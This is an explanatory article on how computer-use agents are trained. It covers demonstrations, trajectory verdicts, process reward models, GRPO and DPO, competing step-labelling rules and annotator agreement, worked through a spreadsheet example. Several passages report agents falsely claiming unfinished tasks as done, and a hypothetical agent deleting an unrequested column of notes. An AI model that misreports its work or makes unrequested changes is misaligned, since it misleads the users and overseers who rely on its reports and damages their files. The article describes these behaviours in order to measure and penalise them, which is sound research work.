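# Training signals for computer-use agents: step-by-step human feedback, process reward models and the cost of annotation

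## What is a computer-use agent, and what signals can train it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through the same interface people use. It takes in the screen as an image and responds with mouse clicks, keystrokes and sometimes typed commands. A user can ask it to file an expense claim or tidy a spreadsheet, and the agent opens the applications and does the task. The underlying model is a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and produces text. General training teaches it much about software, but finishing a task that takes dozens of actions is a separate skill, and developers need further signals about good and bad behaviour to train it.

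People supply many of those signals. They demonstrate tasks for the agent to imitate, judge whether its finished runs did what the user wanted, and sometimes mark whether each action in a run helped or did harm. Marking every action gives the most detail but takes the most labour. In much recent work, researchers therefore try to have other models do the marking, or to train the agent with only one judgment per run.

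### The loop and its record

The agent works in a loop. A program called the harness passes the model the user's instruction, a history of its earlier steps and a new screenshot. The model writes its reasoning and then an action. The harness executes the action and takes the next screenshot. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for building such agents, gives its models twelve kinds of action. For example, a click takes screen coordinates, typing takes a string of text, and a "terminate" action ends the run with the agent's own report of success or failure, which can be false.

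Screenshots take a lot of computation to process, so developers limit how many they give the model at each step. Wang and colleagues include three by default. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a training method for web agents, includes only the latest screenshot, along with the text of all earlier reasoning and actions.

One attempt at a task leaves a record, called a trajectory or a run. In notation adapted slightly from the Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, a collection of human-judged runs for testing automatic judges, a trajectory of n steps is

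τ = (q, o₁, z₁, a₁, o₂, z₂, a₂, …, oₙ, zₙ, aₙ, oₙ₊₁)

where q is the instruction, oₜ the screenshot before step t, zₜ the agent's reasoning, aₜ its action and oₙ₊₁ the final screen. A step is one action together with the screen on which the agent took it. The model in training is the policy, π(zₜ, aₜ | xₜ): the probability of a given piece of reasoning and action in the context xₜ, which holds the instruction, the earlier steps and the recent screenshots.

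A small invented task makes this concrete. A file called expenses.xlsx has ten amounts in cells B2 to B11, which add up to 1,240. The instruction is to put their total in cell B12 and save the file. The agent takes six steps:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double-click expenses.xlsx | The spreadsheet opens |
| 2 | Click cell B12 | The cursor sits in the empty cell below the amounts |
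| 3 | Type =SUM(B2:B10) and Enter | B12 shows 1,180, because the formula misses the last amount |
| 4 | Click cell B12 | The formula bar shows a range that stops one row short |
| 5 | Type =SUM(B2:B11) and Enter | B12 shows 1,240 |
| 6 | Press Ctrl+S | The file now holds the right total |

Step 3 is a mistake and step 5 repairs it. The run as a whole succeeds.

### What the agents can do in late 2026

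The best agents can now handle tasks of this size. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, seeing only screenshots and acting only through clicks and keystrokes. The agents lose most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and they usually still report the work as done.

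Results are similar on *OSWorld*, the standard desktop test, which has 369 tasks. When it came out in 2024, people could do about 72% of them and the best model 12%. By August 2026 the top system on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Agents can earn some of that score without skill at using a screen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a text terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts.

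Long tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, each scored against about 27 checkpoints. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks, and its average partial score was 54.8%. Partial scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September, reports 72.6% on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for a model released in November, lists 89.3% for that model and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline set of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. The GPT-6 Astra score is about seven points higher than the one OpenAI reported on 2.0, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be read as a single trend.

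Full completion rates are much lower than partial scores. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, lists the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial but 41.7% complete, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work tasks there, which go beyond operating a computer.

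In the June tests of OSWorld 2.0, the agents clicked and typed competently, but they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed information that arrived midway and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. These failures bear directly on training because they show that the behaviour in steps 4 and 5 of the spreadsheet run is rare. Most published experiments on training this behaviour use far weaker models than the ones above. For instance, He and colleagues trained open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

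### Demonstrations, verdicts, step labels and scripts

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task. Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 of them on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps. People do not write down their reasoning as they click, so a raw demonstration has screens and actions but no zₜ. Models that Wang and colleagues trained directly on screens and actions solved only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning for each step, and their largest model eventually reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The two results also differ in other ways, including model size and the version of the test, but the added reasoning was a major part of the gain.

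Demonstrations have another limit, which He and colleagues stress. A competent person rarely ends up on the screens where a half-trained agent gets stuck, so demonstrations contain little about how to get out. Judgments of the agent's own runs fill that gap. A trajectory verdict, s, is 1 if the run completed the task and 0 if it failed. A step label, cₜ, is 1 if action t helped (roughly, raised the chance of success) and 0 if it did harm (lowered that chance). For the spreadsheet run, the verdict is 1 and the step labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

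A rule-based verifier is a hand-written script that checks files or application state after the run, so no person has to judge the result. In the example, it would open expenses.xlsx and compare B12 with 1,240. Running the script costs almost nothing, but somebody has to write one for every task, and OSWorld has 369 tasks. These scripts also don't evaluate individual steps. Even the 27 checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 apply to the final state of the machine, regardless of how the agent reached it.

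Scripts can also be wrong. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route, where a script that checks only the waypoints would also accept a driving route. Overly rigid scripts reject correct work over harmless formatting differences. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the original OSWorld tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid.

Developers can also write rules that score single steps by comparing the agent's action with the one in a successful reference run. He et al. object that such rules reject valid alternatives. For example, if the reference run contains a typed formula, an agent that clicks the AutoSum button instead gets no credit. The rules also can't score actions on screens that no reference run reached.

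### Reward models

An outcome reward model takes the whole trajectory τ and predicts the trajectory verdict, returning an estimate ŝ of whether the task got done. Developers either train one on runs with known verdicts or prompt a general vision-language model to act as the judge. He and colleagues evaluated their agents the second way, giving GPT-5 the full trajectory and its screenshots. The hard part is usually in the details of the screen. If the spreadsheet agent had saved the file with 1,180 in B12, an outcome reward model would have had to detect that this plausible total left out a row.

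A process reward model scores each action with an estimate ĉₜ. It can do so after the action, by comparing the screens before and after, or before the action is executed. He and colleagues score actions before execution to avoid running every candidate on a live website. Their model receives the instruction, the action history, the proposed action and the current screenshot with a mark where the click would land, and it returns 0 or 1. At step 3 of the example, it would have to detect that the range is too short from the formula and the visible rows, because the wrong total would not yet be on the screen.

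Process reward models can also guide an agent while it works, by picking the best of several proposed actions. He and colleagues argue that training tolerates these models' mistakes better, because an update averages over many judgments, whereas at run time the agent immediately carries out a bad pick. This argument holds for random mistakes, but averaging does not correct errors that a model makes consistently.

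### From signals to training

The simplest use of a demonstration is supervised fine-tuning: adjust the policy so that the demonstrated steps become more probable. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σₜ log π(zₜ, aₜ | xₜ)

A step the policy gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training concentrates on the steps the policy is less likely to take. Step labels can also determine which steps count toward the loss. Wang and colleagues used a model to flag wrong or redundant steps in their human demonstrations and left those steps out of the loss. In the spreadsheet run, this method would not teach the policy to type the short range, but it would still teach it to check and repair the formula after that mistake.

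Filtered behaviour cloning applies the same loss to successful runs only. When the agent itself generates the runs, they are filtered using a trajectory verdict from a person, a script or an outcome reward model. He et al. describe this method as the most common way to train computer-use agents, and list its weaknesses. Easy tasks dominate the data because they produce most of the successes. The policy has to reproduce the wording of the reasoning as well as the action. Failed runs, which hold most of the information about what to avoid, are discarded.

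Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. The agent attempts tasks, each attempt earns a reward R, and training makes actions more or less probable according to their advantage, Â, which measures how much better things went than expected. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a second model, the value model, supplies the expectation: it predicts the reward from the current situation, and in the simplest form the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. PPO also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. With ρ as the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, it maximises

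min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had probability 0.30. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.36 earns nothing more. If its advantage is negative, neither does lowering it below 0.24.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of run i is

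Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose one of four runs succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have received only +0.58 and the failure −1.73. When all four runs end the same way, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, so running tasks that are far too easy or far too hard is wasted effort. GRPO usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

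### Credit assignment

In GRPO with one reward per run, every step of the run receives the same advantage. The spreadsheet run's advantage of +1.73 makes the policy more likely to repeat every action in it, including the mistake of typing =SUM(B2:B10). Filtered behaviour cloning has the same flaw, since it would copy step 3 as closely as step 5. In one of the group's failed runs, the agent opened the file, clicked the right cell, typed the short range and saved. All four actions get −0.58, although three of them were fine. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is the credit assignment problem.

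Given enough runs, success-or-failure verdicts still separate good steps from bad ones. Suppose the agent types the short range in half of its runs, repairs it in half of those, and does everything else correctly. Three quarters of its runs then succeed. Runs with the right range always succeed, which is 0.25 above the average, and runs with the short range succeed half the time, which is 0.25 below it. The agent opens the file in every run, so that step's credit and blame cancel out. A single run can credit or blame the wrong steps, but these errors are noise, and on average the policy moves in the right direction.

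Averaging away the noise takes many runs, because a single 0 or 1 at the end of each run has to be shared among all its steps. Leading agents needed more than 300 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI estimates that one attempt by GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes. More runs also won't correct a mistake that the agent always repairs. An agent that always types the short range and always fixes it succeeds every time, so its advantages are all zero and it keeps wasting steps.

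Step labels handle both cases because they can mark down step 3 in a run that succeeded and give credit for steps 1 and 2 in a run that failed. The Youtu-Agent Team deliberately collected such cases, and its 346 step labels include bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones. The team defines a correct step as one that makes success more likely, so it overstates the separation when it calls trajectory success and step correctness "orthogonal". Still, the two differ often enough in single runs to matter.

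With step-level rewards, GRPO can also compare alternative actions for the same screen. He and colleagues have the policy propose several actions, score each with the process reward model, and compute the advantages within that group. On the screen before step 3, a formula with the full range would earn 1 and one with the short range 0, and later steps in the run would not affect the comparison. This method requires more judgments. A 300-step run needs one label if the whole trajectory is judged, 300 if each step is judged, and more if each screen has several candidate actions.

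## What do annotators record, and what makes a step correct?

Research groups use different rules to label each step 0 or 1. Typing the short range in the spreadsheet run is an error under one group's rule but acceptable under another's, because the agent fixed it two steps later. Other kinds of human input depend on similar choices, such as which mouse movements count as actions or whether a lucky guess counts as success. These choices affect what a model can learn from the data.

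### Recording demonstrations

Wang and colleagues collected their demonstrations with AgentNet Tool, a recorder that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer. It captures a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard event, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements used by software such as screen readers. The annotators came from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and they worked from a list of about 200 applications and websites. The target was more than 15 steps per task, and the team rejected tasks with fewer than five. Annotators could review and edit a recording before submitting it with a description of the goal. Reviewers then graded each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, based on how clear, varied and complex it was.

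A raw recording is too dense to train on, since a typical task produces thousands of low-level events. Wang and colleagues compress these events with rules that keep only the start and end of a mouse movement, add up consecutive scrolls in one direction, join key presses into a string of text, and turn combinations such as Ctrl+S into a single hotkey action. For example, the dozen or so key presses that enter =SUM(B2:B11) become one typing action.

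Each action also needs a screenshot of what the person saw before taking it. For a click, Wang and colleagues go back to when the mouse began to move, then search further back for the last frame that looks different. In the frame at the moment of the click, the pointer is already over the target, so a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because a recording of someone clicking the wrong menu and then recovering shows the agent how to correct a mistake, which a flawless recording can't. Their method depends on finding the mistakes afterwards, using a model that flags wrong and redundant steps.

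He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, worked on a much smaller scale, with two annotators recording 312 tasks in one day on their own Windows computers. They used a similar recorder called PC Tracker. The researchers had written a few tasks by hand and used language models to extend the list. After finishing a task, an annotator could discard the recording or rewrite the task description to match what they had done. For example, an annotator who set out to total a column and chart it, but only managed the total, could delete the chart from the description and submit a correct demonstration of an easier task.

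Rewriting saves work that would otherwise be discarded. He, Jin and Liu relied on it, along with people's general competence and some rule-based filters, instead of separately checking that each task was done. Rewriting probably also biases the data toward tasks people found easy to finish. He, Jin and Liu set no target length, and 68% of their recordings have ten steps or fewer, whereas Wang and colleagues' demonstrations average 18.6 steps.

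He, Jin and Liu, like Wang and colleagues, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning afterwards. In *UI-TARS*, a report on an early agent that works purely from screenshots, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that is shown the action first can write a plausible justification for it without working out why it was right. To avoid this, they had an early version of their agent propose reasoning and an action several times without seeing what the person did, and kept only the reasoning that led to the person's action.

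ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of the successor model recorded annotators' own reasoning. In a pilot study, they had tried to add reasoning to finished recordings, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. They then asked annotators to talk aloud while they worked. Software transcribed the speech and matched it to the clicks, and a language model tidied the result, so the final text is not a word-for-word record. Expert annotators demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked with unfamiliar software and had to explore, make mistakes and search the web. The novices' recordings contain much of the recovery from mistakes that expert demonstrations lack.

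Reasoning written after the fact can still be useful for training, despite the failed pilot. Wang and colleagues got much of their improvement from it, which suggests that an explanation can help a model even when it differs from what the person thought.

### Correcting the agent's mistakes

Even a novice's mistakes may differ from the agent's, so Qin and colleagues also had annotators work on runs the agent had produced on hundreds of virtual PCs. The team first used simple rules to remove runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing, and then dropped runs that a vision-language model scored low. Annotators reviewed some of the remaining runs, identified the step where an error occurred, and kept only the valid steps before it. In the spreadsheet run, this would keep steps 1 and 2 and discard the repair along with the mistake.

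To teach recovery, Qin and colleagues collected two further kinds of data:

- **Error correction.** The annotator writes the reasoning and action that the agent should have produced on the screen where it went wrong. On the screen before step 3, that means replacing =SUM(B2:B10) with =SUM(B2:B11).
- **Post-reflection.** The annotator leaves the mistake in place and writes the right next step from the screen it led to. If an agent meant to bookmark a web page and closed it instead, the next step is to reopen the page. If B12 shows 1,180, the next step is to notice the missing row and fix the formula.

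Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on this data and computed the loss only on the corrected steps. The mistake stayed in the context, so the agent learned to respond to it without learning to make it.

Fine-tuning of this kind makes the corrected action more probable but doesn't directly push down the wrong one. For that, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse action in the same context. Write a⁺ for the corrected action, a⁻ for the wrong one and x for the context. The loss for one pair is

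loss = −log σ( β log [π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)] − β log [π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)] )

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from after fine-tuning, β is a positive constant, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which each action has a reward r and a person prefers a⁺ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻). If a policy maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the reward of an action equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the context. That term is the same for both actions, so it cancels in the subtraction. Developers can then train the policy on the pairs without building a separate reward model first.

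Suppose the frozen copy gives the full-range formula probability 0.4 and the short one 0.5. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.6. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.34. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.65, which leaves more loss to reduce by shifting the probabilities further, so the policy can end up further from the reference copy.

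The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall even when the correct action becomes less likely. If the probability of the correct, full-range formula fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while that of the short one fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss with β = 1 would drop to 0.24. The probability lost by both formulas would go to other actions that no annotator had judged.

A correction is more informative than a step label. A 0 on step 3 trains the policy to avoid the short range, but a correction also supplies the right formula. Writing a correction takes more skill, because the annotator has to know how to do the task in that program.

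ByteDance's developers later had annotators make corrections during the run. At each step, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 proposes actions with its reasoning, and an annotator either accepts one or supplies a better thought and action. The chosen action runs immediately on a virtual machine or in an isolated browser, and the annotator sees the result on live video. The team regularly replaces the model and the tasks so that annotators spend their time on the model's current weaknesses.

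The UI-TARS-2 developers describe this supervision as strictly on-policy, meaning that it covers situations the current agent reaches. That is true only until the first override, after which the person has steered the run to a screen the agent might not have reached alone. If annotators always replace the short formula before it runs, B12 never shows 1,180 and the data contains no example of noticing and fixing that error. Live correction is good at preventing mistakes, but the post-reflection data in the older method also teaches the agent how to recover from them.

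### Judging finished runs

People can also compare whole runs. On Computer Agent Arena, a public evaluation platform, a user sets a task, two unnamed agents attempt it, and the user votes for the better one. Many votes can produce a ranking of agents, again through a Bradley–Terry model. A vote is a weak training signal for single steps because both runs may have failed. The two agents also soon end up on different screens, so preferring one run doesn't show which of its actions was better than an alternative. Qin and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem because both actions start from the same screen.

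Annotators need rules for awkward cases even when they give a verdict on a trajectory instead of making a comparison. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,019 human-judged runs for testing automatic judges, annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, then wrote down the reason for their verdict. Under one deliberately strict rule, a run fails if the agent did not obtain or check its answer through the environment, even if the answer is correct. For example, an agent fails if it gives a museum's opening hours from memory without checking the museum's website. Without this rule, training on these verdicts would reward correct guesses.

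A run can include mistakes and still count as a success, so the spreadsheet run passes. Sun and colleagues have annotators separately grade each successful run 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency and for alignment, meaning how well the actions kept to what the user wanted. The spreadsheet run would probably get 0.5 for efficiency, the grade for "minor trial-and-error", and 1 for alignment. For failed runs, annotators tag the causes as errors of reasoning and planning, action, perception or memory.

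Annotation guidelines differ on whether side effects make a run fail. Suppose the agent puts 1,240 in B12 and saves the file, but also deletes a column of notes. Under the rules of *CUARewardBench*, the run fails because it made an unrequested change that somebody would have to repair, though extra clicks that change nothing are allowed. Under Sun and colleagues' guidelines, the run succeeds but gets an alignment grade of 0. They found one successful run with that grade and removed it as a safety concern. An outcome reward model trained on verdicts from the first set of rules would learn to penalize such damage, while one trained on verdicts from the second would learn to ignore it unless its developers also used the alignment grade.

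### Four ways to define a correct step

For CUARewardBench, the Youtu-Agent Team wrote its definition of a correct step as an inequality. Action aₜ is correct if

P(success | oₜ₊₁, aₜ) > P(success | oₜ)

where oₜ is the screen before the action and oₜ₊₁ the screen after it. If the probability falls, the action is incorrect, and if it stays the same, the action is redundant.

A recording doesn't show these probabilities, and they depend on who finishes the task. The agent that types the short range half the time and repairs half of those mistakes has a 0.75 chance of success before it types the range. Typing the full range raises that chance to 1 and typing the short range lowers it to 0.5, so the inequality labels both steps sensibly. But this agent always opens the file first, so its chance of success is 0.75 both before and after step 1. Taken literally, the definition makes opening the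 file redundant, although the task is impossible without it.

Likewise, an action the agent is certain to take can't change the probability, because the probability before a step is the average of the probabilities after each possible action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. Annotators need a more ordinary test. The team describes an incorrect step as one whose effects take additional actions to undo. By that test, opening the file is clearly helpful and the short range is clearly wrong.

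The team largely leaves out redundant actions because it found that they do much less harm than wrong ones and are harder to identify reliably. It also labels only what it calls key actions. A key good action greatly raises the chance of success, but the agent is unlikely to choose it. Step 4 of the spreadsheet run is a plausible example, since few agents would recheck a cell that already shows a reasonable total. A key bad action greatly lowers the chance of success but looks tempting, like the short range in step 3.

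For bad actions, these two conditions conflict if both probabilities describe the same agent. An agent that makes a certain mistake 90% of the time already has a low chance of success before making it, and the mistake can lower that chance by at most 0.1. The definition is therefore best read as guidance on which steps to pick. Annotators picked 346 steps from 272 runs, or about 1.3 per run. These steps are good cases for testing a judge, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes in general.

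Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a simpler procedure to label data for *GUI-Shepherd*, a process reward model for Android agents. Their annotators look at an action on a given screen and press a button to mark its contribution to the instruction as positive, negative or unsure. The label depends only on the instruction, the current screen and the action, not on how the run ends. Half of the data has no full run, because Chen and colleagues took single screens from an existing dataset and had an agent take one action on each.

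Chen and colleagues discard every item marked unsure. This removes unreliable labels, but also the screens that people find hardest to judge, which an agent will still encounter in use. The interface also has no button for an action that makes no difference, so annotators have to put such actions in one of the other three categories.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, a system that judges runs for reinforcement learning, go to the other extreme and sort steps into nine classes. Each class has a score that feeds into the reward:

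| Class | Meaning | Score | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task | +0.15 | Yes |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where reading the labels is not enough | +0.10 | Yes |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | Yes |
| Neutral | Ordinary step on the right path | 0 | Yes |
| Off path | Detour, or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | Yes |
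| Missed correction | Carries on past a clear sign of trouble | −0.05 | Yes |
| Meaningless | Needlessly repeats an action with a known result | −0.05 | No |
| Wrong action | Causes a wrong final result, or one that a later step uses | −0.15 | No |
| False claim | Reports an incomplete task as done, with no earlier wrong action to blame | −0.15 | No |

A model assigns these classes. People applied them to only about 20 runs, which the researchers used to tune the model's instructions. For CUAStepBench, their human-labelled test set, Wan and colleagues asked people to mark each of 5,634 steps simply as correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour or an overlooked warning counts as correct if the agent recovers from it. About 500 steps are incorrect by this rule.

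In the last approach, the annotator reads from the beginning, marks each step as correct until one is wrong, marks that step as an error and stops. Qin and colleagues do something similar when they keep only the steps before an error. A model can also do the marking. CUARewardBench describes SEAgent, a self-training agent with a judge model that returns the first error step, and training penalises the agent for that step.

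Stopping at the first error saves annotators reading time and spares them some hard judgments, such as how to label a step that makes sense on the current screen but belongs to a plan that will fail. However, agents can often recover from mistakes in computer tasks, for example by overwriting a wrong formula or reopening a closed page. If an agent makes a mistake at step 10 of a 300-step run and fixes it at step 11, stopping at the mistake would leave 290 steps without labels.

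### One run, three sets of labels

The spreadsheet run shows how much these choices matter. The first column of labels below marks every step, not just the key ones, by whether it helps or has to be undone. The last column gives the CUAStepBench label, with the best-fitting of the nine classes in brackets.

| Step | Helps or has to be undone | First error only | CUAStepBench rule |
|---|---|---|---|
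| 1. Open the file | 1 | 1 | 1 (neutral) |
| 2. Click B12 | 1 | 1 | 1 (neutral) |
| 3. Type the short range | 0 | 0 | 1 (off path) |
| 4. Click B12 to check | 1 | none | 1 (off path) |
| 5. Type the full range | 1 | none | 1 (milestone) |
| 6. Save | 1 | none | 1 (milestone) |

Step 3 is a mistake under the first two rules. Under the CUAStepBench rule it is correct, because the agent overwrote the wrong total before anything used it. The first rule also gives the agent explicit credit for checking and repairing the formula. First-error labelling gives no credit for this, which is a serious loss given how little effort agents put into finding their own mistakes. The CUAStepBench rule marks every step in the run as correct, including the recovery, so its labels are the same as for a run with no mistake.

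The nine classes restore some of that difference. The scores in this run average 0.03 per step, while a flawless four-step run, with two neutral steps and two milestones, would average 0.075. But the choice of class is sometimes debatable. Step 5 also fits "error correction". Labeling step 4 off path slightly penalizes checking one's work, the habit that saved this run, and the step would be neutral if checking counted as part of the right path.

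If the agent had typed the short range, saved the file and stopped, step 3 would be a wrong action under the CUAStepBench rule, because it would lead to a wrong final result. The action and the screen would be the same as before, but the label would change from 1 to 0 because of what happened later.

The final save is also hard to label. An annotator who sees only the instruction and the current screen might mark it correct, since the user asked for the file to be saved. But the save is harmful by the inequality, because the agent stopped there when it still had a 50% chance of repairing the formula. First-error labelling avoids the question by leaving the step unlabelled.

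Seeing later steps helps annotators find mistakes. At step 3, someone who sees only the current screen has to compare the typed range with the rows of the table, while someone who can look ahead will see the agent open the formula and fix it. But the label then depends partly on the agent's later behaviour, which isn't available to a process reward model that scores actions before they run. If the agent repairs the short range half the time, the same screen and action will be labelled 1 in half the examples and 0 in the other half, and the best the model can do is predict 0.5.

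That prediction still ranks the short range below the full one, whose label is always 1. But the gap shrinks as the agent gets better at recovering. An agent that repairs 90% of these mistakes would produce an average label of 0.9, so the signal to stop making them would be weak. Like trajectory verdicts, such labels can't train away a mistake that the agent always repairs.

It also isn't safe to mix labels made under different rules. A process reward model trained on judgments of single screens, like those of Chen and colleagues, would probably flag step 3. That would count as a false alarm on CUAStepBench, even though it would be correct under the rules used to label the model's training data.

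## How far can human labels be trusted?

Two people who follow the same rule can still label the same run differently. In the studies below, two people judging a run separately agreed 79% to 89% of the time. Researchers have published much less about agreement on single steps, and the limited evidence suggests that people agree less about how well an agent worked than about whether it succeeded.

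### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who guessed would still agree on some runs, so raw agreement makes labels look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let pₒ be the share of runs on which two annotators agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "success". Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

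Suppose two annotators judge 100 runs and agree on 86. If each passes 50 runs, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72. If each passes only 10, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. In that case, both pass the same 3 runs and each passes 7 that the other fails, so nearly all of their agreement comes from obvious failures.

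Kappa depends on the mix of successes and failures, so comparing it across datasets is risky. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so two annotators fooled by the same misleading run count as agreeing.

### Verdicts on whole runs

For OSReward, Sun and colleagues recruited six computer-science graduate students, who first tried out the applications themselves. Three of them independently judged each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75% of the runs and split two to one on the other 282, so pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. The team also reports a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators. But the standard formula gives at most about 0.67 for a success-or-failure label with 83.3% pairwise agreement, so the percentages are safer to compare with other studies.

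Two senior reviewers then discussed each split run until they agreed on a verdict. The review also removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. Later, the team re-examined 373 candidates for a hard subset, which consists mostly of runs the annotators had split on. They found that 18 of the 373, nearly 5%, still had the wrong verdict after three readings and, in most cases, a review.

Annotators tend to make mistakes on the same misleading runs, so adding more annotators helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three annotators who were each wrong on 9% of runs would agree unanimously on about 75% of runs, and all three would be wrong on fewer than one run in a thousand. In practice, unanimous verdicts are probably wrong more often than that.

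In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts on web agents labeled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. A second annotator labeled only one agent's runs on one of those benchmarks, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the runs that the original annotators had marked successful and rejected 8. In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, and the expert followed different guidelines from the original annotators, but 8 rejections would be unlikely if the error rate were only a few percent.

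Rosset and colleagues also built their own dataset, CUAVerifierBench. For one part of it, they hired outside annotators, who practiced on ten runs with known answers and then judged 106 runs by a small web agent. Two annotators judged each run. They disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs, for a kappa of 0.57.

Wan and colleagues tested a person on harder runs, the 278 in their CUAStepBench, which they chose because their own automatic judge couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the runs had succeeded. An expert who had taken no part in the labelling judged all of them blind and matched the final verdict on 80.9%. The reported precision and recall imply that the expert passed 30 runs labelled as failures and failed 23 labelled as successes, for a kappa of about 0.62. This result shows how well one careful reader does on difficult runs, not the error rate of the final labels, which went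 through several more checks. People would presumably do better on ordinary runs.

### Labels on single steps

There is little direct evidence on how reliable step labels are. Every step in CUAStepBench has a label, but Wan and colleagues do not report a step-level score for the blind expert.

The nearest blind comparison comes from CUAVerifierBench, where annotators also judged the agent's process, meaning how well it carried out the task, allowing for obstacles it couldn't control. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can get full marks for process even though the task failed. When two annotators gave yes-or-no judgments of the process, their agreement had a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the outcome. They also scored each run against a list of criteria, and when Rosset and colleagues converted those scores into passes and fails with a cut-off at 0.8,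 kappa was 0.36. The scores differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so annotators often gave similar scores that fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. All of these judgments cover whole runs. Labels on single steps could be more reliable because each covers less, but they could also be less reliable because a step's value often depends on what comes later.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement between annotators who labelled failed runs by coding agents that work through a text terminal. For each run, they marked the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, the first visible sign of trouble, and the cause. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted every label with supporting evidence, and both annotators reviewed the same draft. If each of them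 left 90% of the drafts unchanged, they would agree on at least 80% of the labels even if they never read the runs. Terminal output is also text, which is harder to misread than a screenshot. The kappa range is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well two people would agree when labelling screen-based runs from scratch.

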